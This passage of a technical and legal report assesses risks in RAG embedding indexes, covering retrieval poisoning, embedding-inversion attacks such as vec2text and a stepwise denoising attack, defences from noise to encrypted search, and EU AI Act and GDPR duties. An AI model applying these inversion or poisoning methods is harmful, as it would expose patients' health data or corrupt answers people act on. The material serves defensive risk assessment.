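| Letter summaries | Clinicians, and outside doctors who send letters | A doctor reads the summary beside the letters | Add a false allergy, which the doctor may notice |
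| Recall list | The same people | Software books appointments automatically | Leave a patient off the list without anyone noticing |

The last two systems could use the same index, encoder and vector database. Suppose an attacker has planted documents on a subject that brings each system 1,000 requests a month, and 35% of the answers change, as in the Harry Potter test. Each system would then give 350 false answers a month. If doctors catch nine in ten of the false summaries, 35 get through, while all 350 errors in the recall list take effect.

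The IT support assistant holds little confidential data, so a rating based only on leakage would put it near the bottom, even though it accepts text from anyone and staff act on its answers. An index of sealed legal files that two archivists maintain and nobody uses for decisions would have high confidentiality risk but low integrity risk. An assessor should therefore record the two risks separately before combining them into a tier.

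## Judging protections by what they leave recoverable

An organisation whose tests find leakage can alter the vectors before storing them, encrypt them or restrict who can reach them. Published scores for altered vectors often come from inverters trained on unaltered ones, so they only show how well the protection works against an attacker who knows nothing about it. A fair test lets the attacker know the method and retrain the inverter on altered vectors. These protections address only leakage, since a search over noisy or encrypted vectors can still return a planted document.

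### Random noise

The simplest protection adds a small random amount to every number in the vector:

stored vector = φ(x) + σε

Here ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is 0.01 and the vector has 768 numbers and length 1, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28. Random noise is almost at right angles to the vector, so the noisy vector has a length of about √(1 + 0.28²) = 1.04 and a cosine similarity of about 1/1.04 = 0.96 with the original.

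Search still works with this noise because each score depends on only one direction, that of the query. For a query of length 1, the noise changes the score by about 0.01. The password help page (0.89) would still rank above the canteen's opening hours (0.44), although two pages 0.005 apart might swap places. An inverter needs all 768 directions, and the noise adds up across them. The guess that gave Nabo Gass the wrong birthday and town had a similarity of 0.99 with the true sentence, so noise that lowers the similarity to 0.96 can easily hide such details.

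Morris and colleagues tested this on 32-token texts with GTR-base and ten rounds of vec2text. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Noise (σ) | Search quality (nDCG@10) | BLEU of the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
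| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

With noise of 0.01, search lost 2% of its quality and BLEU fell by 87%, according to the paper's appendix. The main text says that search still works with noise of 0.1, but the appendix contradicts this, so an engineer who followed the main text would break the search. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections.

A reconstruction with a BLEU of 10 can still share many words with the original text. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran vec2text on vectors from ten collections with the same noise added. BLEU was between 4 and 9, but ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, was between 36 and 44.

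Noise does even less to hide what a text is about. An attacker who compares a stolen vector with the embeddings of "asthma" and "migraine" is running a search, so noise mild enough to keep the doctors' search working won't stop the attack.

### The denoising attack

The 2023 inverter was not trained on noisy vectors, and Morris and colleagues warned that an attack adapted to noise might do better. Wang, Cui and colleagues built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026). Their attacker can query the encoder but receives only noisy embeddings, with fresh noise each time.

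Retraining vec2text on noisy vectors helps little in this setting, because the corrector works from the difference between the stolen vector and the guess's vector, and both are noisy:

observed difference = (φ(x) − φ(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

The noise vectors ε₁ and ε₂ each have a length of 0.28, and their difference has a length of about √2 × 0.28 = 0.39. As the guess x̂ approaches the true text x, the useful part of the difference between the noisy embeddings shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the corrector ends up responding mostly to noise.

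The attack removes some of the noise first:

1. The attacker sends one text to the encoder repeatedly and measures how much the answers vary. Ten answers of 768 numbers give σ to within about 1%.
2. The attacker trains a network, the denoiser, to remove noise from vectors.
3. The attacker trains an inverter on the denoised vectors, then trains the denoiser and the inverter together.
4. The attacker trains a corrector that compares the denoised stolen vector with the denoised vector of each guess.

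Training a denoiser normally requires clean vectors to compare with, and this attacker has none. Wang and colleagues use a statistical result, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which lets the attacker minimise the average of

|r(y)|² + 2σ² div r(y)

where r(y) is the change the denoiser makes to a noisy vector y, and div r(y) measures how that change varies as y moves. On average, this differs from the true error only by a constant. Suppose each vector is a single number, the noise has variance 1, and the noisy numbers have an average square of 4. A denoiser that shrinks every number by a fraction c has an average loss of 4c² − 2c, which is lowest at c = 1/4. The attacker has found the best amount of shrinkage without seeing a clean number.

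The table gives scores on texts of up to 32 tokens with σ at 0.01. The test texts came from the same collections as the training texts.

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, token F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise on the vectors | 62.5 | 87 | 43.9 | 76 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 50 | 8.5 | 32 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58 | 12.5 | 40 |
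| Denoising attack | 48.8 | 77 | 31.5 | 63 |

The 154% improvement that Wang and colleagues report is a rise in BLEU from 19.2 to 48.8 on GTR-base. The new score is more than three quarters of what vec2text reaches without noise, so the protection only somewhat reduces the attacker's accuracy and requires them to train another model. Denoising before inversion gave 17 points of the gain, and training the two networks together gave most of the rest. The attack worked this well even though the denoiser cut the average squared error in GTR-base's vectors by only 29%.

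Results on other kinds of text depended on how much vec2text could recover without noise. On medical exam questions, the denoising attack raised BLEU from 17 to 49, compared with 67 without noise. On news articles, which averaged about 61 tokens, it scored 8, compared with 10 without noise. A low score on long passages therefore reflects their length more than the noise.

Adding more noise isn't a promising defense. The attack still reached a BLEU score of 40 when the noise was twice the level it had trained on. At that level, Feng and colleagues measured a 15% drop in search quality on a collection of scientific claims, though they used only 100 queries.

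The attack also starts from harder conditions than most thieves would face. Someone who steals noisy vectors made by a public encoder can compute clean vectors for any text, add noise to them, and train a denoiser on the matching pairs. Wang and colleagues didn't test this easier case.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can use the encoder without noise. On 32-token passages, ZSInvert reached a token F1 of 50 to 60 at σ = 0.01, about the same as with no noise. Wang and colleagues, whose attacker received noisy outputs from the encoder, measured only 12 to 15 for the same method. This difference in access may explain part of the gap, but the results are too far apart to average. A tester should give the attacker noise-free access whenever the encoder is public.

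Noise also protects less if the system adds it separately to each copy of a vector. A thief who averages four such copies from different backups halves the noise. An organisation that uses noise should add it once, before storage, and never keep the clean vector.

### Rounding the numbers

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. An 8-bit version divides the range from the vector's largest number to its negative into 254 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one. If the largest number is 0.6, each step is 0.6/127 = 0.0047, and 0.310 is rounded to 66 steps, or 0.312. Many organisations already do this because it cuts storage to a quarter.

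Seputis and colleagues rounded GTR-base's vectors on five collections and tested how well vec2text could reconstruct the original text. Rounding lowered its BLEU scores, which measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original, from 36–63 to 16–27. Retrieval quality, measured by nDCG@10, never fell by more than 0.005. However, vec2text was trained on unrounded vectors, and they warn that an attacker who trained on rounded ones could recover more.

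Retraining the attack should be easier with rounding than with noise, because rounding is predictable. The attacker can round the vectors of their own guesses in the same way, whereas noise added to a guess would differ from the noise in the stored vector. The rounded vector also has 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, far more than the 480 that a 32-token text needs.

The size of the drop is puzzling. In a vector of length 1 whose largest number is 0.2, rounding causes errors of about 0.0005. That is half the smallest noise level in the 2023 test, and that noise lowered vec2text's BLEU score by only eight points. The inverter may be unusually sensitive to rounding, or something else in the test may have contributed. Until someone repeats the test with a retrained inverter, 8-bit storage shouldn't change a rating.

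The same doubt applies to pooling the vectors of a page image, which reduced recovery in an attack that was not adapted to pooling.

### What differential privacy promises for one vector

Differential privacy, which an earlier section applied to similarity scores, can also protect the vectors themselves. The system randomises each vector before releasing it, using a procedure M that satisfies

Pr[M(v) = y] ≤ e^(ε|v − v′|) × Pr[M(v′) = y]

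for any two possible originals v and v′ and any released vector y. With ε at 1 and two originals a distance of 1 apart, the released vector can be at most 2.7 times as likely under one as under the other. A thief who thought the two equally likely beforehand could become at most 73% sure of either.

The guarantee covers one release of one vector. If a patient has ten letters in the index, the thief can combine ten releases, and their limits multiply into a looser one. The limit also loosens as the original vectors get further apart, so this version hides the difference between two wordings better than the difference between two illnesses.

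Kim and colleagues tested two such procedures against Zero2Text on medical papers. One, the planar Laplace mechanism, adds noise in a random direction with an average length of d/ε, where d is how many numbers the vector has. Kim and colleagues report ε divided by d, which makes the settings look stricter than they are. The table converts these settings for text-embedding-3-small, whose vectors have 1,536 numbers. BLEU-1 counts matching single words.

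| ε per number | Total ε | Average length of the noise | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 1,536 | 1 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 2 | 27.4 |
| 0.25 | 384 | 4 | 20.4 |

Zero2Text scored 15.6 on randomly perturbed vectors, so the strongest defence setting removed about three quarters of the recovery above that baseline. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that standard defences don't work against their attack is fair for the weaker settings but too harsh for the strongest.

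They don't report the effect on search, but we can estimate it from the size of the noise. Noise four times as long as the vector, spread over 1,536 directions, changes each score by about 4/√1,536 = 0.10. Noise of that size destroyed GTR-base's search in the 2023 test. Search with another encoder might degrade less, so an organisation would have to measure the loss.

Even the strongest setting gives almost no formal guarantee. With a total ε of 384 and two originals 0.5 apart, the limit on the likelihood ratio is e^192, or about 10^83. Reducing ε to 1 would require noise about 1,500 times as long as the vector. An organisation that cites differential privacy to justify a lower risk tier should therefore state the total ε, the distance it applies to and the number of vectors per person.

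### Secret scaling and rotation

Some proposals transform every vector with a secret that the host doesn't have. The weakest multiplies all vectors by a secret number. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector back to length 1. Multiplying the help page's (2, 1, 2) by 5 gives (10, 5, 10), and dividing by its length of 15 gives (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), the same vector the attacker would get by scaling the original to length 1.

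A secret rotation is stronger. The organisation multiplies every document vector and every query vector by the same secret matrix R, which turns them without changing the angles between them:

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

For example, a rotation R that turns (x, y, z) into (−y, x, z) changes the password question from (1, 2, 2) to (−2, 1, 2) and the help page from (2, 1, 2) to (−1, 2, 2). Their cosine similarity is still 8/9. Search quality doesn't change, but a thief without R can't search the vectors for "cancer diagnosis" or use an inverter trained on the ordinary encoder.

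The protection fails if the thief learns the rotation R. For vectors of 768 numbers, the thief needs the original and rotated vectors of 768 texts, and the original vectors must be linearly independent. ALGEN's fitting step does almost the same calculation with 1,000 pairs. The thief could get the pairs from a leak or through an account that can export vectors.

A thief with no pairs could try the alignment methods described earlier. Mini-vec2vec fits a rotation between two different encoders from about 26,000 vectors each. A rotated copy of a known public encoder should be easier to align with the original, because the two sets of vectors have the same shape apart from differences between the texts. This is a prediction, since Dar did not test a secretly rotated encoder, but 400,000 hospital letters would give a thief plenty of vectors to work with.

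*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) takes a related approach, applying the same random matrix to the stored vectors and to each query. The method is designed to stop users from extracting documents through the system's answers. The paper offers no formal guarantee and measures leakage with existing attacks. An organisation that wants to use the method against database theft would also need to test it against an attacker who tries to work out the matrix.

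### Searching encrypted vectors

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. In a simple version, the server can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by ordinary ones. If a hospital sends an encrypted query (q₁, q₂, q₃), the server can compare it with a stored vector (2, 1, 2) by computing an encrypted score, 2q₁ + q₂ + 2q₃, which only the hospital has the key to read. This hides the query but leaves the stored vectors readable. Encrypting them as well requires multiplying encrypted numbers together, which is much slower.

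Encryption differs from noise and rounding because knowing the method doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key. But it makes search slower. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, lists heavy computation, delays and poor support for approximate search as open problems. Ordinary databases use approximate search to skip most records, but a server that can't read the scores can't easily tell which records to skip. Comparing one query with all 400,000 letters takes about 307 million multiplications with 768-number vectors. An ordinary processor does that quickly, but each multiplication takes far longer on encrypted numbers.

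In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) accept some leakage in return for speed. Their scheme lets the host see which stored vectors are closer to a query but hides the distances between the stored vectors. A rotation leaves those distances visible, so a thief could find groups of similar letters without learning R. The scheme also adds noise to each query before encrypting it, so the host learns less from repeated queries.

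Any scheme that lets the host see which records a search returns still reveals patterns. In one test, the SAGE attack used those patterns alone to work out the category of two thirds of the records. Encryption also protects nothing if the key is stored on a server the intruder has already entered, or if the host stores the passages in readable form.

A trusted execution environment is a faster alternative. The system decrypts and searches the vectors only in a part of the processor that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to inspect. The organisation then relies on the hardware maker and on nobody finding a way to observe the processor from outside.

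### Hiding queries and replacing documents

A user can hide a query from the host by sending it with decoys. If a device sends one real query and nine convincing fakes, the host has a one-in-ten chance of picking the real one. Search quality stays the same because the device discards the results for the fakes, but the host does ten times the work.

Repetition weakens this protection. Suppose a patient asks about diabetes five times, and each time the device draws nine decoys from 1,000 other subjects. Each of those subjects has less than a 1% chance of being drawn each time, so diabetes will almost certainly be the only subject that appears all five times. Reusing the same decoys would help, but they would also have to be as plausible for that patient as the real question. Decoys do not protect the stored documents.

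Feng and colleagues' "shadow queries" sound similar but protect the documents. For each document, a language model writes ten questions that the document could answer. The system stores the vectors of those questions in shuffled order, discards the document's own vector, and keeps a separate list of which document each question belongs to. A thief who inverts a vector gets one question instead of the document.

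In tests on truncated documents from ten collections, the change in nDCG@10 ranged from −0.075, on a collection of arguments, to +0.038. The index holds ten times as many vectors. A language model also has to process every document, so the organisation needs to run that model somewhere it trusts.

Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. This attacker takes one stolen vector, assumes that the nine most similar vectors belong to the same document, inverts all ten, and asks a language model to piece the document together. ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 21 to 45, compared with 69 to 98 for vec2text on unprotected vectors. They didn't test an intruder who also stole the list linking questions to documents and so wouldn't have to guess which vectors belong together.

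Word overlap is also a poor measure here. The ten questions together contained between 48% and 80% of each document's words on average, and vec2text recovers short questions best. One of the example questions asks whether a particular protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma, which reveals the paper's subject. Questions written from a patient's letter could reveal the diagnosis more plainly than a vector of the whole letter does. A tester should count the names and illnesses in the recovered questions before accepting the protection.

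### Controls on access and retention

*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in RAG systems, found a relatively wide gap in protections against data leaking from the vector database itself. Ordinary security controls cover much of that gap without altering the vectors. An attacker who knows about these controls still needs a login, a key or a flaw in the software to get past them.

Permissions work best when the database applies them before the search. The system stores the groups allowed to read each document beside its vector, takes the user's identity from the login, and compares the query only with vectors that user may read. As the shared database example showed, filtering after the search can reveal that hidden documents exist. Filtering first can make approximate search miss results when a user may read only a small part of the index. But a doctor with access to 3,000 letters doesn't need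 approximate search, because comparing a query with all of them takes about 2.3 million multiplications.

Permissions go out of date if the system copies them only when it indexes a document. A tester can remove a staff member's access to one letter and check how long that person's searches still return it. Permissions also don't restrict an administrator, or an intruder with the application's database password.

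Giving each customer a separate index with its own password protects against mistakes in the query filter. A missing condition can't return another customer's letters, and similarity scores reveal nothing about them. The main drawback is the expense of memory, since many small indexes use more than one large one. The separation is much weaker if one application password opens every index, and it doesn't protect against the host's administrators.

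Encryption at rest scrambles the files on disk, so it protects the data on a stolen disk or copied backup, provided that the key isn't stored with it. It does nothing against someone who queries the running database, because the database decrypts the data to answer queries. It would not have protected the open Chroma servers or the records that CodeWall's agent reached through McKinsey's application. Customers who hold their own keys can later revoke the host's access, but the host still needs the key in memory while it searches.

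Deletion protects a record completely once every copy is gone. The database needs to store each document's identifier beside all its vectors, so that deleting the document also deletes its vectors. Some databases only mark a vector as deleted and remove it from disk when they next rebuild the index, so the dummy-letter test from the earlier section should include the files on disk. Backups are harder to edit, so one solution is to encrypt each patient's records with a separate key and destroy the key on deletion. However, the keys also need backups, and a destroyed key can survive in those.

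Short retention also limits what a thief can do with the remaining vectors, but only if the encoder is private. Vec2vec needed about 50,000 stolen vectors to work well, so a query log that the hospital clears every week may never grow large enough for that attack.

### Which protections can lower a rating

A useful test is whether someone who has the stolen vectors, and knows how the organisation protected them, can still search them for a subject. If so, they can find the sensitive records even when they can't recover the exact wording. Noise and rounding fail this test because they are designed to keep the vectors searchable.

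| Protection | Effect on the rating | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at σ = 0.01 | None; raises the attacker's cost | Recovery after training on noisy vectors |
| 8-bit rounding | None | Recovery after training on rounded vectors |
| Differential privacy | Lower only if search still works at a setting that blocks recovery | Total ε, search quality and attribute inference |
| Secret scaling | None | Nothing, since anyone can undo it |
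| Secret rotation | None for a large index; raises the attacker's cost | Leaked pairs and alignment with the public encoder |
| Encrypted search | Lower for the host and for thieves without the key | Where the key is, and what the pattern of results reveals |
| Decoy queries | None for documents; raises the cost of profiling users | Whether repeated queries stand out |
| Shadow queries | None yet | Names and illnesses in the recovered questions |
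| Permissions before search | Lower for ordinary users | Stale permissions and shared passwords |
| Separate indexes | Lower for other customers | Whether one password opens them all |
| Encryption at rest | Lower for lost disks and backups | Whether the key travels with the copy |
| Deletion | Lower for the deleted records | Index files, logs and backups |

A protection justifies a lower rating only against the people it stops. If the hospital encrypts its backups but lets 200 staff accounts export the live index, only the backups can have a lower rating. Protections that only make an attack harder are still worth having when they are easy to add, because a thief with thousands of databases may start with the easier ones. But they are a weak reason to lower the rating of an index of patient letters, since a thief who wants those letters has no reason to go elsewhere and can keep the vectors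 until a better attack appears.

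## What current law and standards say about embedding components

An organisation chooses its own risk tiers, but legal duties apply to a system whatever its tier. The usual reason for giving encoders and vector databases a low tier is that they write no text, but this matters under only a few of the main EU and US rules. The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is its main law on personal data. FIPS 199 is a US federal standard that rates information systems by the harm a security failure could do.

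| Rule | What it depends on | Does it matter that a component writes no text? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | What the model can generate, and how much computation its training took | Usually |
| AI Act, marking of artificial content | Whether the system generates text, images, audio or video | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | What the system is for | No |
| GDPR | Whether the data relate to an identifiable person | No |
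| GDPR, biometric data | The data, and whether the purpose is to identify people | No |
| FIPS 199 | The harm if someone discloses, alters or blocks the information | No |

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate artificial content to mark it as artificial. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. An encoder generates no such content, so in a RAG system the duty applies to the part that writes the answers.

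### Which models count as general-purpose

The AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, meaning models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These companies have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The definition is hard to apply, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion with two parts:

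- Training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose 10^23 operations because that is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. An encoder with 110 million parameters, roughly the size of the smaller original BERT model, would need about 150 trillion tokens.

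A pure encoder normally fails the second part whatever its size, because its output is a list of numbers. The Commission included this part because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. One of the Commission's examples, a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, passes the first part but isn't general-purpose, because it generates none of the listed outputs and does only a narrow set of tasks. None of the ten examples that accompany the criterion is an encoder.

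The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model generates text and may exceed 10^23 operations, but the Commission doesn't count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality and handles a wide range of distinct tasks. Someone could argue that an encoder qualifies this way, since the same vectors can support search, sorting and recommendations. The best reply is that the encoder only places similar inputs close together, and other software does the rest. The guidelines don't settle that argument, and they aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

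An encoder that began as a language model may meet both parts of the criterion if it can still write text. A company that adapted the encoder from another company's general-purpose model may itself have become the provider of a general-purpose model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, explains that this requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original training computation. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that this threshold applies only to companies that adapt another company's model. A company that turns its own language model into an encoder therefore can't use the one-third test to show that the encoder is a separate model.

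Whether an encoder counts as a general-purpose AI model affects paperwork far more than the security of anyone's index. The EU AI Act requires model providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity only for models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That duty covers the model, not a customer's stored vectors. A supplier may be correct that its encoder "isn't a general-purpose AI model", but that doesn't show whether an attacker could invert the vectors.

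### High risk depends on use

The AI Act's high-risk category carries heavier duties, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and registration. The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A search tool that ranks people or documents can therefore qualify as an AI system without generating content.

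A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, or it can have a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of uses as exhaustive.

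Suppose the hospital from earlier sections loads 2,000 job applications into its encoder and vector database, then ranks them against a job description. This ranking is likely to be high-risk, because recruitment is a listed use and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. Using the same software to search public leaflets is not high-risk. Searching patient letters isn't a listed use in itself, even though the letters are much more sensitive than the applications. Classifying systems by use can therefore miss confidentiality problems that would be found by looking at the data they hold.

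Classification depends on the use the provider intended, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the European Commission's draft, a supplier that markets a system for every purpose can't avoid the high-risk category with one line in its terms of service excluding high-risk uses. The Commission also points out that a customer can become the legal provider by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The hospital could become the provider this way if it bought a document search tool and turned it into a recruitment tool, and the supplier's original classification wouldn't protect it.

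Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk category. A recruiter who reads every ranking before choosing whom to interview is part of the oversight that the Act requires of high-risk systems. Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't avoid the category by splitting the system into parts. Several AI systems whose joint output materially influences a decision count as one, so a recruitment tool's encoder, ranker and language model would share a classification.

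The product route matters for the hospital's recall list because it covers medical devices. The 2026 amendments redefined a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A search box for finding pages in a device's manual would normally fall outside the definition. The case for including a search step that can leave a patient off a recall list is much stronger, provided that the recall software is a medical device requiring an outside assessment.

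### The exemption for preparatory tasks

An encoder's supplier is most likely to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some systems with an Annex III use because they pose no significant risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, these cover performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a finished human activity, detecting patterns in past decisions, and doing only preparatory work for an assessment.

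Search arguably meets the fourth condition. The Act's recital 53, part of its explanatory introduction, lists indexing and searching among the file-handling functions that can count as preparatory. Freshfields, a law firm, gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions document classification and the reorganisation of information.

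Two limits remove much of that protection. An Annex III system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or behaviour. Ranking applicants by how well their CVs match a job probably meets that definition. Sorting the same applications into folders by department might not, because it needn't evaluate anyone.

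The second limit is that the draft guidelines exempt preparatory functions only if they are "genuinely separable" from a high-risk system and don't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. An encoder whose vectors determine which applicants a recruiter sees doesn't qualify. A tool that only helps the recruiter find the hospital's interview policy would be more likely to qualify.

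A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duties to document and register. An entry such as "non-generative, low risk" in an internal register doesn't address any of the four conditions for the exemption.

The Commission published its classification guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expected the final version to come out before the high-risk duties apply and authorities to use it as a benchmark, even though it won't bind them.

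### What suppliers owe the system's provider

The provider of a high-risk system may buy its encoder from one supplier and its vector database from another. Article 25(4), in its 2026 wording, requires the provider and any third party supplying an AI system, model, tool, service or component to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The provider of the hospital's recruitment tool could use such an agreement to obtain the encoder's version history and permission to run inversion tests, although the Act doesn't list either item.

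The duty in Article 25(4) doesn't apply to suppliers that make their tools or components public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A provider that downloads an open encoder therefore has a right to its developers' help under that article only if the encoder is a general-purpose model. Otherwise, the provider has to do the testing itself.

When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider has a separate duty to give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where these are relevant to compliance. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The European Union's amending regulation also made breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

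High-risk systems must also resist attacks. Article 15 of the Act lists attacks on confidentiality, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and data poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of the training data. Planting a document in a search index doesn't change the training data, but the document could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. Although the article doesn't mention search indexes, providers should still test for retrieval poisoning.

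### When the AI Act's duties apply

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems listed by use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

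A high-risk system already in service when the Act's rules for that kind of system take effect comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the encoder could be such a change, since it alters every ranking. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which could affect a public hospital.

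Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, but for now a provider has none to rely on for the security of its vectors.

### When a vector is personal data

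None of these dates postpones data protection law. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as reworded in 2026, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions, on correcting bias and on supervised testing. An index can therefore fall outside every high-risk category and still be fully subject to the GDPR.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The definition doesn't mention embeddings and doesn't require the information to be readable. Deciding whether a vector is personal data takes two steps:

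1. Does the vector relate to a person? A vector of a letter about a patient's asthma does, if it still carries that information.
2. Can someone identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use? Recital 26 of the GDPR counts means available to the organisation or to another person, and takes account of cost, time and available technology.

The hospital's index usually stores a record number beside each vector, and its own systems link that number to a patient. The vectors are therefore personal data for the hospital, whether or not anyone can invert them.

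The second step is harder for a host that has the vectors but not the hospital's records. The Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it takes such disproportionate effort that the risk of identification is insignificant. The inversion tests described earlier are evidence of that effort and risk. The high recovery of names and the low cost of training an inverter make identification from short clinical notes look realistic. Identification would look much less realistic from a small index of long letters embedded with a private encoder.

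A failed inversion doesn't settle whether embeddings are anonymous. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection regulators, asked whether someone can still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer facts about them. Embeddings can allow linking and inference even when the text can't be recovered. Embeddings of letters about the same patient often lie close together, which can help link them, and the classifier attacks described earlier infer attributes directly.

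The GDPR also gives extra protection to health data and other special categories. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court held that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a spouse's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. The case didn't concern embeddings, but its reasoning gives the hospital grounds to treat a vector that reveals a diagnosis as health data.

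If the vectors are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for processing them, security appropriate to the risk, and a way to carry out erasure requests in the index. It also has 72 hours to notify its regulator after learning that someone has stolen them, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The hospital would need evidence to claim this exception on the grounds that the thief got only numbers.

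### Pseudonymised data after *EDPS v SRB*

Pseudonymisation means replacing identifying details so that nobody can link the data to a person without additional information, which is kept separately. A host that receives vectors and record numbers, but not the list linking those numbers to patients, is in a similar position to the recipient in *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025.

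The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte under codes, and Deloitte couldn't see who had written them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told the writers about Deloitte. The Court made three points that bear on vectors:

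- A person's own opinions necessarily relate to that person, so a regulator needn't analyse their content or purpose further.
- Pseudonymised data aren't personal data for everyone in every case. They may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects it, at the time of collection. The agency therefore had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

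The second point helps the hospital's host if the host truly can't identify patients. An ordinary host would find that hard to show, because it often knows the encoder and can query it. Under the third point, the hospital still has to tell patients about the host, at least as a category of recipient. The judgment's test can be used for embeddings, but the court did not apply it to them. The case concerned written comments and codes under the data protection law for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's.

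In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a version of the recipient's perspective to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The July 2026 regulation on AI didn't make that change, since it amended only the AI Act and two product laws. Anyone relying on the definition should check whether the separate proposal has since become law.

### Regulators on AI models and on RAG

Under a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant. The first is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and the second is that ordinary queries would reveal it. The Board expects tests against attacks such as membership inference, inversion and reconstruction.

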